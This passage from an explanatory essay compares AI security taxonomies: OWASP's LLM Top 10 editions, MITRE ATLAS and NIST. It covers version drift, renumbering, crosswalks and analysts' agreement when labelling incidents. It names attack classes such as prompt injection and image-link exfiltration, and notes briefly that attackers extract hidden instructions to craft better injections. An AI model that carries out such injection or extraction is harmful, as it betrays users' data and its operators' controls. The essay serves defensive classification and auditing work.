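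The labels in a table row aren't synonyms either. *CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities* (2025) gives "best-fit" matches between its own seven categories, OWASP's 2025 list and ATLAS. It matches "goal misalignment" to excessive agency on OWASP's list, but to prompt injection and jailbreaking in ATLAS. Excessive agency and prompt injection are different problems, but the match is reasonable because ATLAS describes what attackers do, and giving an assistant too many permissions is something its developer does.

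### OWASP's appendix

In the 2025 edition, each OWASP entry had its own links to other frameworks. The 2026 edition has a single appendix instead, which maps all ten risks to nine frameworks and, according to Invicti, cites a fixed version of each:

- MITRE's ATLAS, ATT&CK and CWE;
- NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and its Generative AI Profile;
- the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix;
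- OWASP's own list for agents, its guidance on data security and its scoring system for AI vulnerabilities.

SC Media calls all nine "external", though three are OWASP's own. NIST's attack taxonomy is not among them, so a reader who looks up prompt injection in the appendix won't find NISTAML.015, the closest match in any NIST document. OWASP made the mappings on its own judgement, without needing agreement from MITRE or NIST.

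The fixed versions matter most for ATLAS, which changes every month. Suppose the appendix linked improper output handling to AML.T0077, and MITRE later split that technique in two, keeping the old number for links the victim clicks and adding a new one for images that load automatically. A link without a version would then lead to the wrong half. A link to the July release would still lead to the definition OWASP used, but the reader would have to find an old copy of ATLAS and would not learn about the new technique. OWASP published the list on 3 August, so the appendix cannot cover anything MITRE has added since.

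Research papers go out of date in the same way. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, from May 2026, cites ATLAS version 5.1.0, which dates from November 2025 and has 16 tactics and 84 techniques. By May, MITRE had added more techniques, such as AI Agent Clickbait. Because the paper gives the version, readers can at least tell what it leaves out.

Version numbers are a more reliable sign than dates that a framework has changed. The header of the July 2026 ATLAS file lists 27 May as the last-modified date, but the file includes case studies that MITRE created on 31 July. A company that checked only that date would conclude that its mappings needed no review.

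OWASP's numbers also change between editions. LLM06 meant excessive agency in the 2025 list and means unbounded consumption in the new one. PromptArmor's page correctly used the 2025 numbers in June, but a buyer who checks a supplier report from that month against the new list could mistake a warning about permissions for one about computing costs. OWASP counted more than 10,000 downloads of the new edition in 48 hours, so both sets of numbers are now in use.

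Even the project's leaders have published an analysis that uses the old numbers. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026), LLM08 means vector and embedding weaknesses, while in the published list it means hidden context exposure. OWASP's full labels, such as LLM08:2026, avoid this confusion if people copy the year too.

A larger mapping, OWASP's open-source *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), followed in September. It links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to 25 frameworks, which makes 1,275 possible pairs. At ten minutes a pair, one person could recheck the 51 vulnerabilities against a new ATLAS release in about a day, but rechecking every pair would take more than five working weeks.

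Joining existing mappings together could save this work, but *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2026) treats labels made that way as a weak signal. The paper compares two sources of labels for training a program to match software flaws to ATT&CK techniques. Experts at MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense made one set. The other came from following links from CWE to CAPEC, a list of attack patterns, and from there to ATT&CK. After comparing the two, the researchers trained the program only on the experts' labels.

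A chain of links between frameworks can lose information, and MITRE's own links are an example. ATLAS has a technique for searching technical databases and a narrower sub-technique for searching preprints. Both link to the same ATT&CK technique, T1596, so someone who starts from T1596 can't tell which one the original analyst meant.

IBM's researchers try to limit this loss in *AI Risk Atlas* (2025), which stores the OWASP, NIST and MIT taxonomies together with mappings between them. The mappings follow a published standard that lets the mapper record whether two categories are equivalent or one is broader than the other.

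### How often classifiers agree

Studies of agreement usually report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (P₀ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P₀ is the share of cases on which two analysts agree, and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. If they agree on 80% of cases and chance alone would give 50%, kappa is 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement.

*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) directly tests OWASP's categories. Two of its authors separately labelled 100 randomly chosen GitHub security advisories using the 2025 list. Before they discussed their differences, their agreement was 0.76 on kappa and 0.95 on Gwet's AC1. AC1 is usually higher when most categories are rare, because two people both leaving a rare category blank raises kappa very little.

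These results are good, but the study's design made agreement easier than it would be in most offices. The authors had written a detailed guide for identifying the main way each flaw exposed a system. They could also assign several categories to one flaw, so they didn't have to choose between cause and harm.

Lambros and Wilson found the records behind OWASP's 2026 ranking much harder to label. Three language models each sorted 6,639 records, assigning every record to one of 20 candidate risks or marking it as out of scope. A single reviewer then labelled 1,200 of the records without seeing the models' answers. The reviewer's first label differed from the models' consensus on 75% of these records. After seeing the answers, the reviewer still overruled the models on 553 records, or 46%.

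The difference between those figures means that the reviewer replaced an initial label with the models' label on roughly 350 records. The reviewer may have missed something that the models' labels brought to light, or may have deferred to the models. A second reviewer would have helped to show which happened, and Lambros and Wilson call the lack of one their main limitation.

The models were also much better at some categories than others. When they labelled a record as prompt injection or a supply-chain risk, they were right 93% of the time, compared with 31% for hidden context exposure and 13% for vector and embedding weaknesses. Hidden context exposure scored low partly because attackers often extract an application's hidden instructions to write a better injection, so one record can describe both. In a separate set of 46 incidents that other OWASP contributors labelled, the classification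 reproduced only 26% of the labels.

Each record got only one label, and Lambros and Wilson found that the classifier behind the ranking put too many records under sensitive information disclosure. This fits the suspicion that it labeled thefts by their result rather than their cause, though they don't report how many of those records began with a planted instruction. After they corrected for the classifier's measured errors, prompt injection ranked twelfth in the incident data, with a plausible range from fourth to eighteenth. The correction can't resolve cases where the reviewer chose arbitrarily between labeling the cause and labeling the harm.

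Outsiders can investigate this, because Lambros and Wilson published the labels, the reviewer's decisions and the text of 6,142 records. But they replaced the CVE numbers with their own identifiers, which makes it difficult to trace a record to its source.

Analysts seem to agree moderately well when they label attack steps. For *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026), two researchers checked 147 ATT&CK labels in 25 threat reports and rated how well each fitted MITRE's definition. Their weighted kappa, which penalises small disagreements less than large ones, was 0.67. For *CTI2TTP* (2026), annotators decided which techniques each sentence described and reached a kappa of 0.76 on the paper's new dataset. ATLAS uses the same kind of steps, but it is newer and has fewer case studies to guide analysts, so agreement on its labels may well be lower.

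Language models can agree with a human rater about as well as a second person does. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two people and a model sorted responses to AI incidents into 32 categories. Kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.76 between the two people, and 0.84 and 0.88 between the model and each of them. But for one category, protections against conflicts of interest, the two people reached only 0.17. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports a similar pattern in judging whether incidents fit a given topic. For injuries from autonomous vehicles, average agreement was 0.56 between people and 0.69 between a model and people. For chatbots, it was 0.68 and 0.81. These averages come from only a few pairs of raters, and the paper treats them as a basic check.

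Two people can agree on a label and both be wrong. For *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), the author and an engineer at Meta separately labelled 20 incidents and agreed on every one, a kappa of 1. In two of the incidents, a model had invented legal advice or citations, so the cause fit one category and the legal consequences fit another. Both people labelled these by consequence. If both had labelled by cause, they would still have agreed, but on different labels. Twenty incidents is also a small sample, since a pair who disagreed on one case in ten would still match on all 20 about 12% of the time.

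The MIT AI Risk Repository avoids the choice by sorting its risks twice, by cause and by the area in which the harm occurs. It held 777 risks from 43 taxonomies in 2024, and *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) reports that it now holds 1,725 from 74. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) adds another scheme. It claims wider coverage than ATLAS, OWASP's list and the threat reports of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, because it combines security with privacy, fairness and reliability. That may help an auditor who needs a broad checklist, but it would not help the analysts of Ruth's case, who already had too many labels that fitted.

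### What the labels are good for

With a shared label, people don't need to recognise the same attack under different names. If a researcher tags a flaw in one email assistant with AML.T0077, a team running another assistant knows to check how its own product handles images and links.

Labels also expose gaps in testing. If Ruth's supplier had run 200 tests for prompt injection and none for improper output handling, a table of tests by category would show that nobody had checked the image loader. Insurance buyers can look for gaps in coverage the same way. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* compares the threats in these catalogues with what named insurance products cover, exclude or leave unmentioned. The choice of label could then affect whether a claim is paid. If Ruth's policy covered data breaches but excluded prompt injection, she would have good reason to label the incident a data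 breach, and her insurer would have good reason to label it prompt injection.

A full set of labels is poor evidence that a product is safe. A supplier could run one easy test in each of OWASP's ten categories, pass them all and truthfully report complete coverage. Ruth would learn more by asking which image addresses the supplier tried, and whether any belonged to a domain on its approved list.

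Label counts also don't show how common a risk is, because they depend on whether the people counting file each theft under its cause, its harm or both.
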